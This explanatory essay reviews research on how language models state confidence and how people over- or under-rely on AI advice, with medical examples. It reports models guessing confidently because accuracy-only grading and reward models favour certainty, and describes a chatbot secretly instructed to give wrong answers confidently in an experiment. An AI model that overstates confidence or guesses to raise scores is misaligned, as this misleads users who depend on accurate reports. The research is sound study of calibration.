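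OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article on the same research, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Of the questions each model chose to answer, o4-mini got about 24% right and the GPT-5 model 46%. But o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, meaning the share of all questions answered correctly, so a company that chose by accuracy alone would pick it, even though it guessed more often and gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

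Training on human preferences also contributes to overconfidence. Developers ask people to compare responses, train a "reward model" to predict which ones people will prefer, and reward the language model for responses that the reward model rates highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested several reward models on identical responses with a high or low confidence score attached. All of them tended to prefer the version with the high confidence score.

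*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with emphatic phrases of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters also showed no preference for emphatic certainty, but they tended to reject hedges. Training on such preferences can therefore make a model seem certain just by removing "I think" and "possibly", because readers take plain statements as certain.

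Steyvers and colleagues conjecture that the way models generate text is another cause. A model writes one word after another, so once it has given an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. The explanation may then argue as firmly for an answer to which the model assigned a 46% probability as for one to which it assigned 99%.

### Three ways to obtain a model's confidence

The simplest source of a confidence estimate is the probability the model assigns to its answer, which Steyvers and colleagues used. Chatbot users normally see only text, and even researchers can't always get these probabilities. The method works best when the answer is a single letter or name. A treatment plan can be worded in many ways, so a sentence in it may have a low probability only because the model could have phrased it differently. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting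 Hallucinations in Explanations* notes that such signals often match factual correctness imperfectly, especially in open-ended text.

Reasoning at length before answering can also inflate the probability a model assigns to its answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that their model usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so it then gave that answer a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. On the training questions, these probabilities still separated right from wrong answers fairly well (AUC 0.72), but they were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36.

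The second method is to ask the model how sure it is, which anyone can do. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the stated confidence of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and a Llama 2 chat model was often better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. Calibration improved when the models listed several possible answers before rating them. The finding suggested that asking could avoid the damage that tuning does to the probabilities.

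Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They asked the models about all four options of each exam question and measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether the option was true, a stated percentage, and a stated level from "very low" to "very high". For the larger Llama model, the ECE was 0.11 with the first method, 0.41 with percentages and 0.45 with the verbal scale. Percentages did worse than the probability of "true" in all six tuned models. The test is hard because three of the four options are wrong, so a model that gives 90% to nearly every option does very badly. But a clinician who asks about a wrong diagnosis also needs the model's confidence to be low.

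The same study found that models rate their own answers too highly. The researchers placed the same answer either in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had given it, or in the user's part, and then asked the model how likely it was to be right. Average confidence in the "own" answer was 16 points higher when they used the probability of "true", 18 points higher with percentages and 27 points higher with the verbal scale. The researchers went through all four options in turn, so the model had not necessarily chosen the "own" answer, and the answer's position in the conversation was enough to raise confidence.

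This suggests a simple correction: paste the model's answer into a new question as if it were the user's, and ask for a rating. This reduced the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the method. The effect varied widely between models. When confidence was given as a percentage, the effect was 35 points for the larger Qwen model but under 2 points for the larger Llama. None of the six models was a leading commercial one.

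The third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July (or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Any one of these dates alone would look like a fact, but the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes such incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief about the answer.

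A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked the same model ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it always answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, so at least five of the ten replies gave the same wrong number. Models that reason step by step no longer make this mistake, but a model that learned mostly from texts recommending an outdated treatment may recommend it every time. Repeated sampling also multiplies the computation needed for each answer.

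In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple version of this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, checked whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced the number of right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

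### Whether hedging words mean anything

Most people will never see a model's confidence as a percentage, so it matters whether its ordinary wording conveys the same information. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open models 142 factual questions without asking for a confidence level. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Only 2.1% were emphatic, which fits the finding that human raters discourage hedging without encouraging emphasis. Hedged answers were wrong more often than the others (64% against 40%), but the wording separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUC of only 0.56.

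They also asked each question with an essential detail removed. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time, and 52% of the answers they did give were wrong. Hedges appeared in 27% of these wrong answers, not detectably more than the 22% for wrong answers to the complete questions. Only 5.7% of the attempted answers noted that something was missing or stated what the model had assumed. A clinician who forgets to mention that a patient is pregnant could likewise get an answer with no hedge and no note that information is missing.

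The experiment may understate what the models can do. The researchers told them to answer "accurately and concisely", which could discourage hedging, and used the lowest reasoning settings available. An instruction can greatly change wording, as it did when Maida and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to take the strength of guideline recommendations into account.

Even with such an instruction, readers have to know what the model's words mean. Unlike most people, a model might use "probably" when it is 90% confident and "perhaps" when it is 70% confident. That would still be useful if the model did so consistently, because users or software could learn what each word means. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. Liu and Cohan told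 the models to hedge when uncertain. For each sentence in a response, they sampled more responses to the same question and used the share that didn't contradict the sentence as the model's internal confidence. The average across all of a model's sentences with "probably" is the confidence that the word stands for in that model.

Within one set of questions, these averages were fairly stable. For GPT-5, they predicted the confidence behind new sentences with an average error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rose to 0.26 when Liu and Cohan applied the averages from one set to another. The same word stood for different levels of confidence in different subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower errors, 0.08 within a set and 0.12 across sets, partly because its internal confidence was nearly the same whichever hedge it used. This made its confidence easy to predict, but it also meant that readers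 could learn almost nothing from its choice of hedge.

Most models kept their hedges in roughly the same order of confidence across sets of questions. Much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For the largest Qwen3 model, the average correlation between the orders was 0.88, but it fell to 0.27 when the researchers excluded sentences without a hedge. A user can therefore learn something from the presence of a hedge but very little from whether it is "likely" or "possibly". The study measured agreement between a model's own responses, not accuracy, so a consistent model could still be confidently wrong.

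### Training with a reward based on the Brier score

If grading by accuracy teaches models to guess, a different reward might teach them to state their confidence correctly. The usual method for training reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues, at MIT, added a penalty based on the Brier score. The model must give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and its reward is

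$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 95% confidence earns 0.9975, and a wrong one at 95% costs 0.9025. A wrong answer at 10% costs only 0.01.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question. If it states 60%, it gets a penalty of 0.4² = 0.16 when it is right and 0.6² = 0.36 when it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

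$$0.6 \times 0.16 + 0.4 \times 0.36 = 0.24$$

If it states 95%, the penalty is tiny when it is right but large when it is wrong:

$$0.6 \times 0.0025 + 0.4 \times 0.9025 \approx 0.36$$

Understating confidence also increases the expected penalty. If a model has a chance *p* of being right and states a confidence of *q*, its expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The stated confidence affects only the second term, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise.

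The penalty alone would be a bad reward, because a model could avoid it entirely by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The point for a right answer prevents this. If a model states its true chance *p* of being right, its average total reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and the deliberately wrong one earns 0.

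This depends on the penalty having a limit. The logarithmic score, another common measure of confidence, has none. Under it, the 60% answer would earn about −0.07 on average even with the correct confidence, so the model would score higher by deliberately answering wrongly. Damani and colleagues proved that their reward is highest when the model gives both the best answer and the correct confidence, and that other penalties with a limit can be made to work too.

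In training, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of how uncertain it is, and a confidence figure. A program checks the answer and computes the reward. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same question and makes the model more likely to produce text like the above-average attempts. Over thousands of questions, this should favour confidence figures close to the model's real success rate.

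Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The first figure in each cell is for the similar questions, and the second is the average for the other six sets.

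| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Same, plus a second model trained to rate the answers | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |

The model with the ordinary reward got 37% of the first set wrong and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence for almost every answer. Adding the Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Most of the improvement came from the change in reward. When the researchers only asked the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before rating its confidence, its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

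The results for other kinds of questions are more relevant to a doctor, whose questions won't resemble the training set. The ECE on these was 0.21. If all of that was overconfidence, the model's average stated confidence was about 77%, and 56% of its answers were right. That is far better than the ordinary model, but the error is still too large for anyone to rely on the stated confidence. The experiments used one small model, and none of the test sets consisted of clinical decisions.

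*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after calibration training, models produce only a few different confidence values, and give the same values to right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes this to the training, which can learn only from confidence values that the model produces. If every attempt at a question comes with "95%", the attempts differ only in whether the answer is right, so training cannot reward "60%".

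*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* trains the model to give its confidence as a direct numerical output instead of written text, and reports the best accuracy and calibration among the methods it compared on mathematics and programming. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps written confidence but also uses the confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning. Both methods are recent, and they may work differently on clinical questions than on mathematical ones, where a program can check every answer, because many treatment questions have no single right answer to reward.

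### Training for a listener and training to abstain

A well-calibrated number doesn't help if the surrounding text sounds certain. One alternative is to train the wording through its effect on a reader. Damani and colleagues describe work by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), who trained a "speaker" model with a simulated "listener", a second model that infers from each response how confident to be in it. The speaker's reward is low when the listener is confident in a wrong answer, so training encourages the speaker to express doubt in whatever form the listener detects.

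This addresses the problem that Steyvers and colleagues found, because it covers everything in a response that conveys confidence, including length and level of detail. But it works only as well as the simulated listener imitates people. Human readers trusted longer explanations more, so if the simulated listener ignored length, the speaker could still write long, persuasive wrong answers.

A model can also decline to answer when its confidence is too low. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper proposes adding a rule to each test question: answer only if you are more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A mistake therefore loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

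The penalty makes answering worthwhile only above the threshold. At the 50% threshold, a model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. At the 75% threshold it would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer on SimpleQA, o4-mini would have averaged −0.51 points per question and the small GPT-5 model −0.04, so even the GPT-5 model would have scored slightly higher by never answering.

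Developers could use the same scores as rewards in training and vary the threshold from question to question. A model that learned to follow the stated threshold could then be cautious about drug doses and guess freely in a quiz. Some evidence suggests that models can adjust in this way. Kalai and colleagues (2026) told the small GPT-5 model that only right answers counted and that it should guess if unsure, and its accuracy rose above o4-mini's. But Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a test with unanswerable questions, on which ordinary training for reasoning often made models worse at declining to answer.

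Someone also has to choose the threshold, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake could do, which depends on the use and the user. At a threshold of 75%, the model withholds every answer that has a 70% chance of being right. A specialist considering possible diagnoses might want to see those answers with a warning, while a student who would copy them into notes might be better off without them.

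A single threshold or percentage also works poorly for a long answer. A doctor who saw a confidence of 60% for the whole meningitis plan that GPT-3.5 gave Schwartz and colleagues would have known to check it, but not which two items were dangerous. Liu and Cohan's method could do better, because it gives each sentence its own confidence by testing whether other responses contradict it. It would still miss an omission, such as a failure to mention removing the catheter from a patient with a yeast infection of the blood, because there would be no sentence to rate.

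## The view that people check too little

A confidence score helps only if the user acts on it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions, with 60% confidence in 20 of its answers and 97.5% in the rest. Ten answers are wrong, including eight of the 20 doubtful ones. A doctor who looks up those 20 can catch as many as eight errors, but one who accepts every answer makes all ten mistakes, just as she would have without the scores. On the view that people check too little, most users accept answers without checking them, and better models or better wording won't change that.

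*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence. Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles on which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer confidently on others.

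Participants opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Average confidence was 77% with access and 65% without, and it wasn't detectably lower among people whose set included more wrong chatbot answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of delegating a task and judging the result. Checking an answer takes only a little arithmetic, so a lack of specialist knowledge can't fully explain the result.

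### Fluency as a sign of truth

A colleague who explains a treatment clearly has usually studied it, so fluency is a fair guide to a person's knowledge. This guide does not work for language models because their wrong answers can be as fluent and coherent as their right ones, as Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) note in their review of how people deal with AI errors in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*.

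Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested what happens when a model is convincingly wrong. They asked 80 online workers to judge whether difficult claims about topics on Wikipedia were true. Some workers saw only the claim, some also read ten Wikipedia passages, and some read an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from the same passages. GPT-3.5's verdict was correct for 78% of the claims.

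| What workers read | Accuracy, all claims | Where GPT-3.5 was right | Where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Overall, the explanations were as useful as the passages, and workers needed one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, workers did worse than those with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they probably didn't notice a difference. Many wrote that an explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted the passages, when its quotations or reasoning were in fact wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the topic and simply trusted ChatGPT.

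Si and colleagues also tried showing arguments for both sides, and showing the passages alongside the explanation. Both reduced reliance on wrong explanations, but neither made workers more accurate than the passages alone did. Blanchard and colleagues find a similar pattern in later research, where explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources and visible inconsistencies tend to reduce reliance on wrong ones. They suggest that an explanation may only make an answer feel complete, while a source makes it easier to check.

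A fluent answer may also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, because the chatbot nearly always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In one experiment, people without the chatbot declined 32% of the time and answered 28% of the questions correctly. Those who could consult it declined 2% of the time and got 11% right. In another, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the chatbot and 76 with it.

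These experiments don't isolate the effect of fluency, though. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that people may have trusted the AI for other reasons, or that having any answer at hand may have made it easier to commit to one. To separate these causes, researchers would have to present the same wrong answer in smooth and in halting prose. Steyvers and colleagues came closer to isolating fluency when they found that making an explanation longer was enough to raise confidence.

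### A run of right answers

It makes sense to trust a system more after it has been right many times, but users often learn that an answer was wrong only if they check it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who learn the truth about the AI when they verify an answer, but get a noisier, overly optimistic signal when they use it unchecked. This is an assumption of the model, not a finding about people, but it is plausible. If one answer in ten is wrong and a doctor checks five at random, there is a 59% chance that all five are right. She may then check fewer, and any mistake she misses will seem like another success. Some mistakes will never be discovered because the patient recovers anyway.

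The experimental evidence is less clear. Matzen and colleagues found in one experiment that people caught fewer obvious errors from a more accurate AI, but their later experiments did not consistently show this. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, but they may have arrived with that trust rather than developed it by seeing the AI succeed repeatedly.

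Better evidence comes from another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, in which some participants learned after every puzzle whether their answer was right and earned money for correct ones. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right answers. The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which mattered more. Clinicians seldom get either on this scale, and feedback on a treatment decision may take months.

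### The first answer seen

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one sees. With AI, it means a user judges the proposed answer before forming her own, and may look mainly for reasons to keep it.

Marcoccia and colleagues' last experiment is consistent with this. They displayed the chatbot's answer automatically, so participants saw it before they could commit to an answer of their own. Without money at stake, they answered 7% of the questions correctly, compared with 27% for people who saw no AI answer. Missing knowledge can't explain that gap, so some participants must have given up answers they would have got right on their own. The result is surprising given earlier research on advice from other people, which found that people usually move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion.

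Anchoring is not the whole problem, because people who answer first can still follow an AI's advice too closely. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) studied 159 participants who made predictions about people's incomes. One group predicted first and then saw the AI's prediction with a calibrated confidence score. These participants were more accurate and better calibrated than those without AI, but Cau and Spano attribute the improvement to people moving too closely to the AI's predictions and confidence, not to weighing its advice critically. People who copy an AI's confidence scores will look well calibrated only when those scores are well calibrated.

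Confidence scores can still help. Well-calibrated scores made people's decisions more accurate in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, an experiment in which 184 people solved logic puzzles.

### The effort of checking

Even a user who suspects an answer may decide that checking isn't worth the trouble. The decision depends on the chance *p* that the answer is wrong, the chance *d* that a check would reveal the error, the loss *L* if nobody catches it, and the cost *c* of the check. Checking pays when

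$$p \times d \times L > c$$

If 5% of answers are wrong and a check catches 80% of errors, a doctor has to check 25 answers on average to catch one mistake. At three minutes each, that takes 75 minutes. Checking is clearly worthwhile if the mistake is a fatal drug dose, but probably not if it is a clumsy phrase in a patient leaflet.

Overconfidence in AI distorts this calculation even for someone who reasons perfectly. A doctor who believes that only 1% of answers are wrong will expect to need 125 checks, taking more than six hours, to catch one mistake, and may stop checking for that reason alone.

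People respond to financial stakes. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for a right answer and deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, participants consulted the chatbot less often and got more questions right. But time pressure had less effect on whether people accepted AI answers than the effort account might suggest. Shaw and Nave's participants followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they consulted when they had 30 seconds per puzzle, and 74.6% when they had no limit.

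The convenience of AI can also lead people to skip checks they would otherwise make. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which people answering medical questions checked facts significantly less and performed worse when they had access to AI.

### Credit for the AI's success

People also misjudge how much of a good result was their own work. In *Harder Than You Think*, a series of eight experiments with 2,440 participants, people judged their own performance more accurately when help came after a delay or when they had to choose to get it. Immediate, automatic help may be harder to distinguish from one's own thinking. AI summaries that appear unrequested are closer to this kind of help than chatbots, which answer in seconds but only when asked.

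People can also forget which material came from them and which came from the AI. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites research in which people became worse at telling the two apart within a week, with the largest decline when they had mixed their own work with the AI's. Someone who remembers the AI's insight as her own sees less reason to check the next one. Students who overestimate their own scores after using AI may also be crediting themselves with the AI's work.

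The effect on confidence depends on what people hand over. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) gave participants diagnostic decisions with varying support for memory and judgment. Confidence matched accuracy most closely among those who worked unaided. Handing over judgment alone led to overconfidence, while handing over both memory and judgment led to underconfidence.

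Perhaps participants who still had to remember the details felt that the decision was theirs, while those who handed over both tasks knew how little they had contributed. Or full support may have made people more accurate without a matching rise in their confidence, which would fit the paper's title. Either way, people don't always take credit for the AI's work. Underconfidence isn't safe either, since Cheatle and Banks describe it as a known driver of automation bias. A junior doctor may fail to check because she thinks she already knows the subject, or because she assumes the AI knows more than she does. Telling her to be more modest would help in the first case but make things worse in the second.

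### What users do while they work

Most of these experiments record a final answer and infer from it whether the person checked. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged what people did as they worked. Their 77 participants used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had inserted plausible errors into the chatbot's answers, and a browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying.

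Participants whose final work contained few of the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start, move through the pages in small steps and edit what they pasted. Those who let more errors through skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept returning to the chatbot's answer. Some of them hesitated, but they consulted only the chatbot, asking it a follow-up question and then accepting the false information anyway.

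These are correlations, and a hurried or uninterested participant might copy more and miss more errors with any source. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made it hard to finish without it, which probably increased reliance. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes an experiment in which most people rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question.

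Outside the laboratory, people question answers more often than these results might suggest. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from two collections of real conversations. About three-quarters of the replies responded to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked, and 28.7% of those either asked for evidence or confirmation or disputed the answer. Both were more common when the answer expressed uncertainty, so hedges seem to prompt some scrutiny in ordinary use.

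The figure doesn't show how often people verify answers. It doesn't count users who opened a textbook or searched the web without mentioning it, or those who stopped replying. It does count "Are you sure?" as checking, even though that brings another answer from the same model. Another language model sorted the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it labelled as checking or challenging, but nobody measured how many such replies it missed.

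The answers themselves also made checking hard. Almost a third appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address in the saved record. Some of the apparent carelessness may be due to this lack of links.

### When accepting an answer unchecked is sensible

The main difficulty for the view that people check too little is that accepting an answer unchecked is a mistake only if checking would have been worth the effort. Biswas and Lin did not measure whether the answers were right, so their data can't show that users questioned too few of them. If nearly all were right, questioning 28.7% could be more than enough, provided that users picked the doubtful ones.

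Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, far more often than a good current model would be on such puzzles. Participants with access to it followed bad advice far too readily, but they were still more accurate overall than those without it, at about 51% compared with 46% when the results for right and wrong advice are averaged.

The same reasoning applies to Si and colleagues' results. Workers who read GPT-3.5's explanations scored 8 points higher than those who read the passages when the explanations were right, and 19 points lower when they were wrong. If those effects held for a model that was right 95% of the time, workers would score more than 6 points higher with its explanations than with the passages, in less than half the time. The effects might not hold if errors became that rare.

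Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation, because the chatbot was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions on which it would fail, and someone whose chatbot usually gets film trivia right might reasonably have expected a good answer. With money at stake, people with access to the chatbot lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about 1 cent for people without it. Declining every question would have cost nothing. The larger loss doesn't prove bias, though, because people couldn't foresee it.

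A sensible decision by the user also doesn't guarantee a good result for the person affected. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, proved that accurate advice can lead a perfectly rational person to make worse decisions by changing what she bothers to find out. A simplified version of their treatment example shows how.

Suppose that, of 100 patients, 30 would benefit slightly from a treatment (+1 point each), 10 are severely ill and would benefit a lot (+3 each), and 60 would be harmed (−3 each). Their doctor can't tell them apart without a test, which places a burden on her equivalent to 0.5 points per patient. Treating everyone would do far more harm than good. Testing everyone and treating only the 40 who would benefit gains the patients 60 points, against a burden on the doctor of 50, so she tests.

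Now an AI correctly divides the patients into two groups of 50. The first contains no severe cases, 20 patients who would benefit slightly and 30 who would be harmed. Testing this group would gain 20 points and cost 25, so she neither tests nor treats them. The second contains all 10 severe cases, 10 patients who would benefit slightly and 30 who would be harmed. Testing this group gains 40 points and costs 25, so she tests them. The patients' total benefit falls from 60 points to 40, but the net benefit after the cost of testing rises from 10 to 15, so by that measure she was right to test fewer patients.

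The AI made no mistakes and the doctor showed no bias, but her patients were worse off because she weighed the cost of testing against the benefit to them. Under Chen and colleagues' assumptions about the cost of information, this can't happen when there are only two possibilities, such as ill or well, but many diagnoses involve more than two.

To distinguish sensible time-saving from bias, researchers need to know what users believed about the AI's accuracy and how much time and effort checking would have taken. If people accept answers unchecked because they estimate the error rate correctly and the likely harm is small, they are sensibly saving time. If they greatly overestimate the AI's accuracy, they are overconfident in it, even if their choice follows logically from that belief. If they know the error rate and still accept wrong answers that they could check in a second, neither the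 effort of checking nor ignorance of the error rate is a good explanation. Matzen and colleagues' letter-search experiment is close to this last case because its false boxes were so easy to check.

Sensible users should also check more when errors become more likely or more harmful, and less when checking becomes harder. In the experiments with payments, participants responded in the right direction, but judging whether they responded enough requires knowing how accurate they thought the chatbot was. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether people relied on the AI, while far fewer measured doubts or attempts to verify. A better experiment would tell people the AI's true error rate, randomly vary the consequences of an error and the difficulty of checking, and record each check as well as the final answer.

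## The view that ignoring good advice is the larger error

Checking helps only if the person doing it can tell right answers from wrong ones. A doctor who checks ten correct answers and rejects two of them has made her patients worse off. Some researchers think this underreliance is, or soon will be, a larger problem in medicine than overreliance, because AI advice is becoming better than the judgment doctors replace it with.

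The best-known argument for this view is an August 2026 opinion piece in JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health policy adviser, wrote it with the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal. They argue that language models already match or outperform doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. They expect AI to be ready to do some of this work alone by 2030.

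Emanuel and his co-authors think that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor's review is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", as Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) quotes them. Their first reason is that people, especially experts, tend to distrust advice from algorithms even after learning that it is more accurate than their own judgment. Their second is that doctors who use AI regularly may lose the skills they need to supervise it.

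Some of the comparisons they cite strongly favour the AI. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as few doctors would in practice when facing such a case.

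Two of the four authors stand to profit if regulators accept AI that works without doctors. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at a firm that invests in healthcare, according to *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary in The Medical Republic. Vinod Khosla disclosed his stake in his son's start-up in a later co-written essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, and added that doctors supervise the AI there. These interests are a reason to check how the four chose their evidence, but don't make their argument wrong.

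That choice looks selective in places. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) notes that they dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they relied on a trial of GPT-4, which is also long out of date. They admit the main weakness, that most of the evidence comes from simulations. Emanuel blames this on the lack of rules for approving AI care, paying for it and assigning liability, which makes trials with real patients hard to run.

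### When review lowers accuracy

The central claim is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an AI answers a share *a* of questions correctly. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of its right answers. The final accuracy is

$$a + (1-a)\,c - a\,w$$

The second term is what review adds and the third is what it destroys. Review helps only if the errors it corrects outnumber the right answers it overturns, which happens when

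$$a < \frac{c}{c+w}$$

A reviewer who corrects 40% of the AI's errors and overturns 10% of its right answers breaks even when the AI is right 80% of the time (0.4 / 0.5).

| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected per 100 answers | Right answers overturned | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12 | 7 | 75% |
| 80% | 8 | 8 | 80% |
| 90% | 4 | 9 | 85% |
| 95% | 2 | 9.5 | 87.5% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 9.9 | 89.5% |

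The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but as the AI improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn by mistake. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel made the same point about an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. If the reviewer caught 40% of that system's errors, she would still do net harm if she overturned more than about one in 2,500 of its right answers.

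The doctor in the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no cases was close to her break-even point. She rejected 8 of the AI's 75 right answers and avoided 9 of its 25 errors, so she got 76 right, one more than the AI alone. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, the same habits would have made her less accurate than the AI alone. Improving on the AI is even harder when a question has more than two possible answers, because a doctor can reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one.

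But the reviewer's habits, which the table holds fixed, may change as the AI improves. If she learned that a system was right 95% of the time and deferred to it more, she might overturn only 1% of its right answers and correct 30% of its errors. Accuracy would then rise from 95% to about 95.6%. Better AI therefore makes review harmful only if doctors are slow to adjust or can't recognise the remaining errors.

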